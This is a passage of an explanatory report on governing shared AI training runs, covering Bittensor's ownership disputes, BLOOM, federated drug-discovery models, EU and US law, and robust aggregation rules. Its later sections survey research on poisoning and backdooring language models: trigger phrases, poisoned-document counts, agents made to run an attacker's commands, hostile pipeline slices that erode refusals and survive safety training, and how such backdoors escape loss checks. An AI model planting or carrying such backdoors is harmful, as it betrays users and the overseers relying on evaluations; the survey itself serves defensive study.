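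Bittensor's own documents support part of Dare's wider charge. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated in August, acknowledges that the triumvirate used to hold the network's master access directly. A replacement was still in development. In June, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) described its aim as moving decisions away from "a centralized team at the Opentensor Foundation", the body behind the network. Control was therefore concentrated, and the network's own plans aim to change that. Dare also said that Steeves commanded the other key-holders. The documents do not show this, and Steeves has not responded to the claim.

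A prominent community member in turn accused Dare of selling subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO as he left. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* notes that nobody had independently verified this and that Dare had not publicly addressed it. Subnet 3's token lost almost 63% of its value in a day, and its holders bore that loss whichever man was right. The model remained available because its parameters were already public.

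On the evening of the exit, Steeves promised a new way of deciding who owns a subnet. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*, he later said that a vote by token holders had been planned a year earlier but postponed. Under the new rule, which arrived in July, holders can lock up their tokens to build a score called conviction, which grows with the amount locked and how long it stays locked. If a subnet is over a year old and the combined score exceeds 10% of its outstanding tokens, ownership passes to the account with the highest score (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*). An intermediate upgrade made takeovers cheaper as a side effect, and in August the network raised the threshold to 18% and applied it to a single account's score instead of the combined score, as Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) describes.

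This makes a subnet's owner easier to remove, which partly answers a complaint about entrenched power. But for a training project, it means the coordinator can change because an investor has locked up enough tokens. The new owner may know nothing about the model or may not share its participants' goals.

### BigScience and the making of BLOOM

BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, divided authority in almost the opposite way. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project from 2021 to 2022. Volunteers from several hundred institutions joined working groups on data, model design, evaluation, law, ethics and other subjects. Training took place on Jean Zay, a publicly funded supercomputer near Paris, using 384 graphics chips for about three and a half months. Participants shared the decisions, but because one operator ran the machines, the project did not need to check updates from strangers.

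The choice of languages shows how this worked. The organisers started with a list of widely spoken languages for which they had fluent speakers. Three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they committed to selecting sources and guiding how the project processed them. The finished model had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. English made up only about 30% of the training text.

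This rule gives influence to people willing to work for it, which a vote or a weighted average does not. Groups gain nothing by exaggerating their interest, because a group that claims to care about Yoruba has to find the Yoruba texts. But the rule favours languages whose speakers include researchers with spare time. German, Japanese and Russian were all missing from the official list, although they have far more speakers than many languages on it.

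The participants also wrote an ethical charter, which set out shared values such as inclusivity, openness, responsibility and multilingualism but had only moral force. The licence was binding. It let anyone download and modify BLOOM but prohibited certain uses, including giving medical advice, predicting whether a person will commit a crime, and producing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions.

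The licence could keep the group's values in force after the group disbanded, at least on paper. It is hard to enforce because a downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, where nobody is watching, and because someone has to be willing to sue. Critics also objected that a licence with forbidden uses is not open source, because the usual definition allows no restrictions on how the software is used. Covenant AI's permissive licence forbids no particular uses, so its participants have no grounds under it to object to any lawful use.

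### Companies that train on private data

Competitors usually can't publish their working papers the way volunteers can. In MELLODDY, ten drug makers, including Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, wanted better predictions of how molecules behave in the body without revealing which molecules they were studying. Together they had more than 2.6 billion experimental measurements on over 21 million molecules.

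The companies split the model into two parts. They all trained one set of layers together, called the trunk, which learned to describe molecules in general. Each company also had its own final layers, called the head, which used that description to predict the results of its own experiments. Companies sent out only their updates to the trunk, and secure aggregation combined these so that the coordinator saw only the sum. Each company kept its head private, so rivals could not learn what it was measuring.

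Heyndrickx and colleagues reported in 2023 that the project improved every company's predictions on average compared with training alone. The improvements were largest for predictions of a drug's safety and of how the body absorbs and removes it, probably because companies have more in common there than in the diseases they choose. Adding more data kept improving the predictions, with diminishing returns.

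The division also spared the companies most of the disagreements described in the previous section. Each company set its own aims in its private head of the model, so they only had to agree on the shared trunk. Each also tested the model on its own records and could have seen if the collaboration had made its predictions worse. A public chatbot is harder to divide this way because, even if each owner wants a private head, the chatbot's answers also affect many people outside the participating companies.

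In more recent drug discovery projects, companies still keep their own data, but who is in charge varies. In 2025 AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other companies began training OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules bound to them, on their unpublished structures. The software company Apheris runs the network that connects them. Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which opened in September 2025, lets smaller biotechnology firms use models trained on Lilly's research in return for contributing to training. The smaller firms may benefit from this exchange, but Lilly has already chosen the project's objective.

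### Taking a contribution back

When a participant leaves an ordinary federated run, its influence on the model remains. The coordinator could record all the participant's updates and subtract them, but everyone else's later updates were computed from parameters that already included those updates. Removing the influence properly would require retraining from the round in which the participant joined.

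FlexOlmo avoids this by keeping the contributions in separate places. It is a mixture of experts, a model in which some layers come in several alternative versions, called experts, and a small component called the router decides how much each expert contributes to the processing of a token. In simplified form, the output of such a layer is

output = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

where x is the list of numbers coming in, Eᵢ is expert i and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, who presented the design in 2025, build the model in four steps.

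1. Ai2 trains a model on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a new expert and trains it on private data next to the public one. The public expert and all the shared layers stay frozen, so that every owner's expert learns to work with the same partner.
3. The owner hands over the expert and a short list of numbers that helps the router recognise suitable text. The data stay where they are.
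4. Whoever assembles the model places the experts side by side, without needing to train them together.

An owner can withdraw by having its expert and router entry deleted. This removes one term from the sum, and the router's weights adjust among the remaining experts. No other parameter depended on the owner's data.

The researchers tried models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. Removing the expert trained on news lowered performance on news and hardly changed performance on other tasks. But the seven "private" collections were stand-ins that Ai2 had put together, so no newspaper or hospital had to decide whether to trust the result.

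The guarantee has limits even if the design works as well with real owners. Deleting an expert from the official model does not remove it from copies that people have already downloaded. An expert may also reveal some of its training text. And if the assembler later fine-tunes the whole model, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests, each expert will influence the changes to the others, so deleting one will no longer remove all of its influence. Participants would have to give up the right to withdraw fully, forgo joint post-training, or repeat the post-training after each departure.

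The assembler can also leave out an owner's expert if it turns out to contain a backdoor, without asking anyone to train again.

### Who answers in law

Laws on advanced AI mostly place duties on one responsible party. In the European Union that party is the provider, which the AI Act defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this definition applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, when a consortium develops a model, the provider is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts.

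A consortium can therefore influence who counts as the provider through the agreements it signs, but it can't agree that nobody is the provider. Covenant AI published its model under its own name, so it would likely be the provider if it offers the model in Europe. The 70 or more participants would probably have no duties as providers.

Under the European Commission's test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B needed about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^23, which is above the threshold. INTELLECT-1 is below it, at 6 × 10^22 by the same estimate.

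Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, responsible only for the modification. The guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation that went into the original model. For Covenant-72B, a third is about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, and the fine-tuning used about 6 × 10^21. If a separate organisation had done that fine-tuning, it would have decided how the model answers people but fallen below the threshold by a factor of about 25, so computation, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to who shaped a model's values.

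A consortium with private data can also find the provider's duties hard to meet. The AI Act requires the provider to publish a summary of the training content, even for open models. A coordinator that receives only model updates cannot write this summary unless the participants tell it what data they used.

The most relevant US laws are state laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is in force. New York's RAISE Act, signed in amended form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is about 210 times as many as Covenant-72B used and far more than any run described here.

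A larger shared run would make it difficult to decide who counts as a frontier developer. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines one as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use the necessary computing power. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Suppose 20 participants share equally in a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Each has used 10^25, a tenth of the threshold. An organiser that started the run but supplied no machines could argue that it used no computing power.

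New York's law partly resolves this question, because it defines a person to include a joint venture, an association and any "group of persons acting in concert". Together, the 20 participants exceed the threshold. California's law does not define a person, so a court there would have to rely on other law. No court appears to have ruled on either law in such a case.

The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, fall on large frontier developers. Both states define these as developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). Five independent firms with revenue of $400 million each are not affiliates, so their consortium could spend as much on training as a giant company and remain outside the category. If New York treated the consortium as the developer, it would still have to decide whether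 to add up the members' revenues. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026) and could perhaps settle this question.

New York still requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report on each new model and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. California allows 15 days for incident reports. New York's fines apply only to large developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, so they are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

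Where a model is developed can matter as much as its size. New York's law covers models developed "in whole or in part" in the state, so a single volunteer's machine in Brooklyn might bring a worldwide training run within its scope. The law exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share computing facilities. The state laws may be challenged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a light national standard.

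None of these laws specifies how participants should divide the cost of a fine or lawsuit. New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, so members of a consortium could blame one another.

### What to put in the agreement

A consortium can settle much of this in writing before training starts. Each clause below is based on something that went wrong or right in one of these projects.

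1. **Who decides what.** List all eight decisions with a named holder for each, and give post-training its own entry. Covenant-72B's participants did nearly all the computing and had no role in the 1.3% that taught the model to answer people.

2. **How to add something.** BigScience let any three fluent speakers add a language if they did the work. A similar rule for subjects or test questions would let a minority improve the model without having to win a vote.

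3. **Changes of rule.** Require notice, a waiting period and a way for participants to block a change. Bittensor's planned system has a delay of one to two days in which up to 32 reviewers can cancel a proposal, but the review is no check at all until somebody fills the seats. The clause should also cover the platform on which the run depends, since Bittensor changed its ownership rules repeatedly within months.

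4. **Keys and accounts.** Publish who can alter the software, the storage and the discussion channels, and how to replace them. Dare and Steeves could argue about who controlled the triumvirate partly because outsiders had no way to check.

5. **Money.** Hold enough in reserve to finish the run, in a currency that no participant can move by selling. Anyone with a large stake should disclose sales in advance.

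6. **Private data.** Let every participant test the shared model on its own records before accepting it, as the drug companies did. In return, each should give the coordinator a description of its data good enough for the public summary that European law requires.

7. **Permitted uses.** If the participants want to forbid some uses, they need a licence that binds later users, and somebody with the money and the duty to enforce it. BLOOM's licence supplied the first of these. A charter alone supplies neither.

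8. **Leaving.** State whether a departing participant's contribution stays in the model, and who keeps the checkpoints, the name and the community's channels. If withdrawal must be possible, the model has to have separable parts from the beginning, as in FlexOlmo. Public checkpoints protected Covenant-72B when its developer left the network, but they also make a complete withdrawal impossible.

9. **Legal responsibility.** Name the organisation that will act as provider or developer, and give it the right to the information and money that it needs for the job. With 72 hours to report an incident in New York, it can't begin by asking 70 participants which of them is in charge.

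10. **Disputes.** Appoint an outside arbiter with access to the logs. Covenant AI and Bittensor's co-founder conducted their dispute in posts on X while the token's price fell, and months later the main charge is still unresolved.

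## What poisoning experiments show a single participant can do

Poisoning means corrupting a model through contributions to its training. A participant may do this on purpose, or may pass on an outsider's bad data without noticing. So an agreement restrains only the participants who intend to keep it and know what their machines are sending.

### Three aims and three means

Attackers can have different aims. Some want to make the model worse at everything. Others want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a certain phrase, is present. An attacker may also want to erode the model's refusals, so that it answers dangerous requests from anybody. These aims can overlap, since a backdoor can switch off refusals only for people who know the trigger.

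The means depend on what the participant contributes. Someone who supplies text can poison the data. Someone who trains locally can send any update at all, including one that no data would ever produce. In pipeline parallelism, a participant can alter the layers it holds. (Participants who generate answers for reinforcement learning can also submit bad ones.)

A coordinator watching the loss will usually notice an attempt to wreck the model, because the loss is an average over ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this by training pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text included some corrupted material. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly in line with

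relative increase = C·εᵃ

where ε is the corrupted share of the text, and C and a are constants fitted to the runs. Doubling the corrupted share therefore multiplies the damage by 2ᵃ. Both constants changed with the model's size and during training, so a coordinator could not work backwards from the loss to the amount of poison. It could see that something was wrong, provided it knew roughly what loss to expect.

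A backdoor barely affects this average. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test passages and raises the loss on that passage from 3 to 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00007, too little to notice. In practice, the test text probably doesn't contain the trigger.

Weakened refusals can also go unnoticed, because ordinary test text contains few dangerous requests. In one experiment in *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a fifth of the participants training an 8-billion-parameter model used unsafe conversations. The model's safety score fell from 76 to 21, while its score for general conversation rose slightly.

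### A few hundred documents

The best-known result on poisoned data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained three models in each configuration to account for random variation. The amount of text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

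The backdoor was harmless. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, from the perplexity of the model's output, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning.

The backdoor took hold at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but at none of them with 100. By the end of training, it raised perplexity by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is enough to mean noticeably garbled text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes did not change the pattern.

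Before this study, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, so larger models, which train on more data, would be harder to poison. One likely reason the percentage matters so little is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the model has few chances to unlearn the response. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the extra clean text.

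The same pattern held for two other behaviours. In one test, researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to answer dangerous requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on whether this second backdoor worked. The fine-tuned model still refused dangerous requests without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

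Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic post-training, or whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. Two 2026 studies help answer these questions.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to implant a much more dangerous behaviour. They built agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and tried to make them run an attacker's program on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then put each model through three stages of post-training on clean data.

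The backdoor survived, and in the most successful set-up its trigger was a kind of text that turns up naturally in users' requests. In that set-up, the largest agent issued the malicious command in 51% of single attempts, and for 93% of the requests it did so at least once in 32 attempts. With a trigger that an attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads, the figures were only 2% and 11%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, so these tests did not reveal the backdoor.

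But this behaviour needed far more poisoned data. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed completely at every model size. With 2,500, the agents issued the command for fewer than 2% of triggered requests, even when given 32 attempts. The successful runs used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar threshold in fine-tuning. It describes 161 runs meant to train a 4-billion-parameter agent to make hidden tool calls. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when these were nearly half of the training set, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set. It also means that 250 is not a universal figure, since the number needed depends on the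 behaviour and the stage of training.

### Why a limit on each participant's share gives little protection

Suppose 100 participants contribute equally to a training set of 1.1 trillion tokens, the size of Covenant-72B's, so that each supplies 11 billion. If 420,000 poisoned tokens are enough for a simple backdoor, a hostile participant needs to corrupt only one token in 26,000 of its own contribution. To prevent this by limiting shares, the coordinator would have to cap each participant at less than 0.00004% of the data, and would then need more than two million participants to fill the training set.

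The participant could also fit the data for the harder agent backdoor well within its allowance. If the backdoor takes a fixed 100 million tokens, that is less than 1% of the participant's data. If it takes a fixed 0.1% of the whole training set, that is a tenth of the participant's data.

In its account of the gibberish study, Anthropic calls poisoning somewhat "defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also says that attackers' main difficulty has been getting their text into a training set. Both points are reasonable for a company that collects text from the web, but they are much weaker for a consortium with private data, where the attacker is already a participant and nobody else can read what it contributes.

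These experiments, however, trained each model in one place, with the poisoned documents scattered among clean ones. In federated averaging, one participant would hold the poisoned text, and the coordinator would average that participant's update with many honest ones, which could weaken the backdoor in every round. None of these studies tested whether 250 documents would still be enough, so a consortium should treat the figure as a warning about limits on participants' shares of the data, not as a forecast of how many documents an attack would need.

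### Poisoned updates, 2018 to 2020

A participant who sends updates has more direct control over the model than one who only supplies text. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, were the first to study poisoned updates as a separate kind of attack. They simulated federated training of an image classifier and a next-word predictor for phone keyboards. Their backdoors made the classifier mislabel cars that had a chosen feature, or made the predictor complete certain sentences with a chosen word.

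A single hostile participant, selected in a single round, could give the shared model a backdoor that worked every time, while the model stayed accurate at its main task. The attack relied on sending a very large update, which plain averaging does not prevent. In the keyboard simulation, 8 hostile participants out of 80,000 were enough for the backdoor to work half the time, while an attacker who could poison only the data needed 400 participants for the same result.

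Bagdasaryan and colleagues also pointed out that secure aggregation, which keeps participants' data private, prevents the coordinator from spotting a strange update or tracing it to its sender. Even without secure aggregation, the researchers could make hostile updates similar enough to honest ones to escape several kinds of detector.

The obvious remedy is to limit the size of every update. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reports that, in a handwritten character recognition task, this considerably reduced the success of the attacks known at the time. In a reproduction reported in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), however, backdoors in models trained on Reddit comments and other short messages still worked between 43% and 70% of the time under such a limit. Adding random noise to the updates lowered these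 figures only modestly.

Attackers could also adapt. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attacks that stay within the size limit and others that spread one backdoor across several participants. By 2020, research suggested that federated learning was easy to poison and hard to defend.

### The case that large deployments are hard to poison

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that much of this research had assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. Some attacks required control of up to 25% of the participants. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones. Someone who could take over that many phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords than by poisoning the model.

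One paper proposed more realistic limits on what an attacker could do. An attacker might get poisoned data onto 0.1% of the devices in a large deployment, or take full control of 0.01% and send any updates it liked. Within these limits, the paper tested stronger attacks for wrecking the model than earlier researchers had used.

Poisoned data did little damage. On a task of classifying shoppers by their purchases, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.3%. Hostile updates did more harm under plain averaging, reducing accuracy on the same task to 76.4%. (For handwritten characters, the paper puts the loss from hostile updates at about 10 points in its introduction and about 2 in its results.) A simple limit on the size of updates kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point on all three tasks, even when 1% of the participants were hostile. It protected the model about as well as more elaborate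 aggregation rules and used far fewer computing resources.

Much of this safety comes from the coordinator of a large deployment picking only a few dozen participants for each round, out of thousands or millions. If 0.01% of participants are hostile and each round uses 50, a hostile participant will appear in only about one round in 200, and honest participants can repair the damage in the rounds between.

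Shejwalkar and colleagues used a different argument for consortia of up to a hundred organisations, in which all members take part in every round. They simulated 50 organisations, some of whose customers supplied bad data, and found no effect on accuracy even with plain averaging. They also found none when all the bad data came from customers of the same few organisations. They did not test hostile updates from an organisation itself, which they considered unlikely because banks and hospitals sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and face legal penalties.

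The table below compares these assumptions with two smaller kinds of run. The second column covers a consortium of ten known institutions, and the third covers a permissionless run like Covenant-72B, with about seventy participants.

| Assumption | Consortium of ten | Permissionless run of seventy |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01% of participants send hostile updates | Fails, because one is already 10% | Fails, because one is already 1.4% |
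| Each round uses a small random sample | Fails, because everyone takes part | Fails, because most submitted updates count |
| Nobody takes part under several names | Holds | Fails, though the hardware makes extra identities expensive |
| Contracts and professional maintenance deter attacks | Holds | Fails |
| The coordinator limits the size of updates | Depends on the coordinator | Holds for Covenant-72B |

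The consortium's safety therefore depends almost entirely on its contracts and on each member's security. That may be reasonable protection against a member that would be ashamed to be caught. It is less effective against a disgruntled employee or a hacked server, which would have a tenth of the influence in every round until somebody noticed. Secure aggregation also makes the contracts harder to enforce, because the coordinator can't tell whose update did the harm.

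Most of the reassessment's reasons for confidence do not apply to the permissionless run. Covenant-72B's validator used most of the updates it received, so a hostile participant whose updates scored well could take part in most rounds. The run's scaling of updates is close to the simple defence that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend. Its scoring by loss should catch most attempts to wreck the model, but a backdoored update can reduce the loss just as well as an honest one.

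The reassessment's largest limitation is that it covers only wrecking. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose this aim partly because it can affect every user and because slight damage can go undetected. For example, a company whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. They acknowledge in an appendix that poisoned data can plant a backdoor even in systems with the best defences of the time, although the same simple method has no effect when used to wreck an undefended system.

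The reassessment found that limiting how much data each participant may use is highly effective against attempts to wreck a model with poisoned data, because those attempts need a lot of it. The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor suggests that the same limit would do little against one. The reassessment's experiments also used small networks for images and shopping records rather than language models, so they could not test whether poisoning erodes refusals.

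### A hostile slice of the model

Pipeline parallelism seems to give a participant less power than federated averaging does, especially in the middle of the model, where a participant never sees the input text or the model's answers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a participant could still plant a backdoor.

In one experiment, researchers divided a chat model with one billion parameters into four equal slices and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. One hostile participant, who could change only the second slice, tried to make the finished model answer dangerous requests whenever a trigger was present. The researchers then used a separate safety model to judge the answers.

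With the trigger, the attacked model gave safe responses 6% of the time, compared with 80% for a model that had the same finance training without an attack. The attack barely changed the validation loss, measured on conversations that the model had not trained on, and the model still learned its finance task. An earlier attack on pipeline training had tried to wreck the model instead, which Ersoy and colleagues note a coordinator could easily detect by watching the loss.

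They then gave the finished model further safety training, as a careful coordinator might. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests, though the same training removed a cruder version of the attack. A coordinator who tested its safety training only on a crude backdoor could therefore trust it too much.

The study tested only one model, one slice and one fine-tuning task. It also made the attack easier by letting the attacker know the starting model and exactly which layers it would hold, so the attacker could prepare in advance. Ersoy and colleagues reply that shared fine-tuning normally has to start from an open model, and that an attacker could prepare for every possible slice with extra work. This reply is less convincing for a run that trains a model from scratch, as Agora did, because the attacker has no finished model to prepare with beforehand.

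The hostile participant also held the only copy of its slice. Agora keeps many copies of every slice, and the honest copies might dilute a hostile change or make it stand out. Long and colleagues proposed periodically transforming neighbouring slices, which might spoil a change prepared in advance. Ersoy and colleagues tested neither idea, nor any other defence during training. They took the safety training and the test requests from the collection they had used to build the backdoor, so the 60% figure could be quite different with other material.

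Even so, the result shows that hiding the text and most of the model from a participant is not enough to prevent them from changing how the model behaves.

### Larger models, realistic defences and real attacks

It is still unclear whether larger models are easier or harder to poison. In the agent experiments, the attack succeeded on 13% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests the opposite trend. The poison it tested was public web discussions meant to make models prefer one named thing over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

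*ToxScreen* (2026) covers models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and finds no steady trend with size. Backdoors that removed refusals were strong at 8 and 12 billion parameters but weak at 4 billion and below. Backdoors that changed the sentiment of an answer worked at several sizes up to 12 billion but failed at 7 billion and 70 billion. One 8-billion-parameter model resisted a backdoor that worked on almost all the others, yet it was among the most susceptible to losing its refusals. The targeted behaviour and the particular model probably matter as much as size. None of this work is enough to predict reliably what would happen in a shared run much larger than Covenant-72B.

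The evidence on defences is just as incomplete. The pre-training experiments did not filter out the poisoned documents, which a coordinator with access to the text would at least try to do. Hu and colleagues expect filtering to be difficult, because a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document and the ones they used looked like ordinary writing. They recommend also checking an agent's commands before they run, since this works however the backdoor got in. In a federated run, the coordinator may be unable to filter at all and would then have to rely on how it combines and checks the updates. Researchers have mostly tested those methods against attempts to wreck the model, or on small models.

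Researchers carried out the attacks in all these experiments, so they knew what they had planted and how to look for it. None of the studies documents a backdoor in a real shared run. This is only weak reassurance, because a successful backdoor would barely change the loss or the usual test scores and might go unnoticed until someone used it.

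## Combining updates so that a few bad ones cannot dominate

A coordinator that cannot read the participants' data still chooses the aggregation rule, the formula that turns their updates into one change to the shared model. Plain averaging counts every update in full, however strange it looks. Researchers have proposed many replacements that should still work when some participants are Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything, through malice or error. This includes a participant whose faulty graphics card produces random numbers and one that plans its updates after studying everyone else's.

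### What robustness means

Suppose f of the n participants are Byzantine. Ideally the coordinator would average the n − f honest updates, but it doesn't know which ones they are. An aggregation rule is Byzantine-robust if its result always stays near that honest average, whatever the other f participants send. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, make this precise:

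(distance from the result to the honest average)² ≤ κ · (spread of the honest updates)

The spread is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their average. Each rule has its own κ (kappa), and a smaller κ means a more robust rule. The permitted error grows with the spread because bad updates are easier to hide among honest ones that differ a lot.

A plain average has no such κ because one participant can move it anywhere with a large enough update. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that changing the shares pₖ does not help unless that participant's share is zero.

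No rule can be robust once half of the participants are Byzantine. Suppose five participants send values near 1 and five send values near −10. The coordinator can't tell from the values which group is honest, and any answer it gives will be far from at least one group. It would need outside information, such as trusted test data. In a small consortium, a few hostile participants are enough to reach this limit. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), two of four participants were hostile, and two standard robust rules gave exactly the same large error as plain averaging.

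Some error is unavoidable even when most participants are honest. Bareilles and colleagues prove that when f of n participants are Byzantine, κ is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. Among 100 participants, this minimum is 0.125 if 10 are Byzantine, 2 if 40 are, and 24.5 if 49 are. The coordinator therefore has to assume a limit on f. That assumption has little basis in a permissionless run, since one person can join under many names.

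### Median and trimmed mean

The simplest robust rules treat each parameter separately. Suppose seven participants propose changes to one parameter. Five are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04. The other two each send −10. The plain average of all seven is −2.11, so the parameter would move in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median, which an earlier section considered as a voting rule, takes the middle value for each parameter. Here that is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the two bad participants had each sent minus ten million.

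To compute the trimmed mean, the coordinator sorts the values, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. Removing two values from each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.97. The coordinator also discards the honest values 1.1 and 1.2, because it cannot know in advance which end the bad values will be on.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses both rules. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error of the trimmed mean is at most

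b/√s + 1/√(s·n)

where b is the Byzantine share of the participants, s is the number of examples each participant holds and n is the number of participants. Recruiting more participants reduces only the second term. The first term, which comes from the bad participants, shrinks only if each honest participant has more data, so that the honest updates resemble one another more closely. The median has an additional error term of 1/s, but its proof needs weaker assumptions.

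### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that selects one participant's whole update. It works in three steps.

1. The coordinator measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

   score(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the nearest neighbours j of i

3. It uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

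With seven participants and two of them bad, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 has neighbours at 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, so its score is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The scores for the updates of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2 are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09. An update of −10 has neighbours at −10, 0.9 and 1.0, so its score is about 240. Krum selects 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

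Two colluding participants can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the update closest to all the others. If one sends −100 and the other sends −15.8, then −15.8 is exactly the average of all seven values. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to a set of points, so the rule selects −15.8. Krum avoids this by counting only distances to near neighbours.

The proof for Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so tolerating one bad participant takes at least five participants and tolerating two takes seven. This condition guarantees that every score includes the distance to at least one honest update, and bad participants therefore cannot win merely by agreeing with one another. (*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly altered Krum is robust whenever f is below n/2.)

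The original proof also requires the honest updates to contain little noise. If two of seven participants are bad, the true gradient has to be more than seven times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest participant's estimate. Larger batches of data reduce the noise, but the gradient shrinks as training converges, so the condition becomes harder to meet late in a run.

Using a single update also wastes everyone else's work, so practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. They also show that when one of 100 participants is Byzantine, Krum's κ is at least 0.98, while the theoretical minimum for any rule is about 0.01.

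### Geometric median and centred clipping

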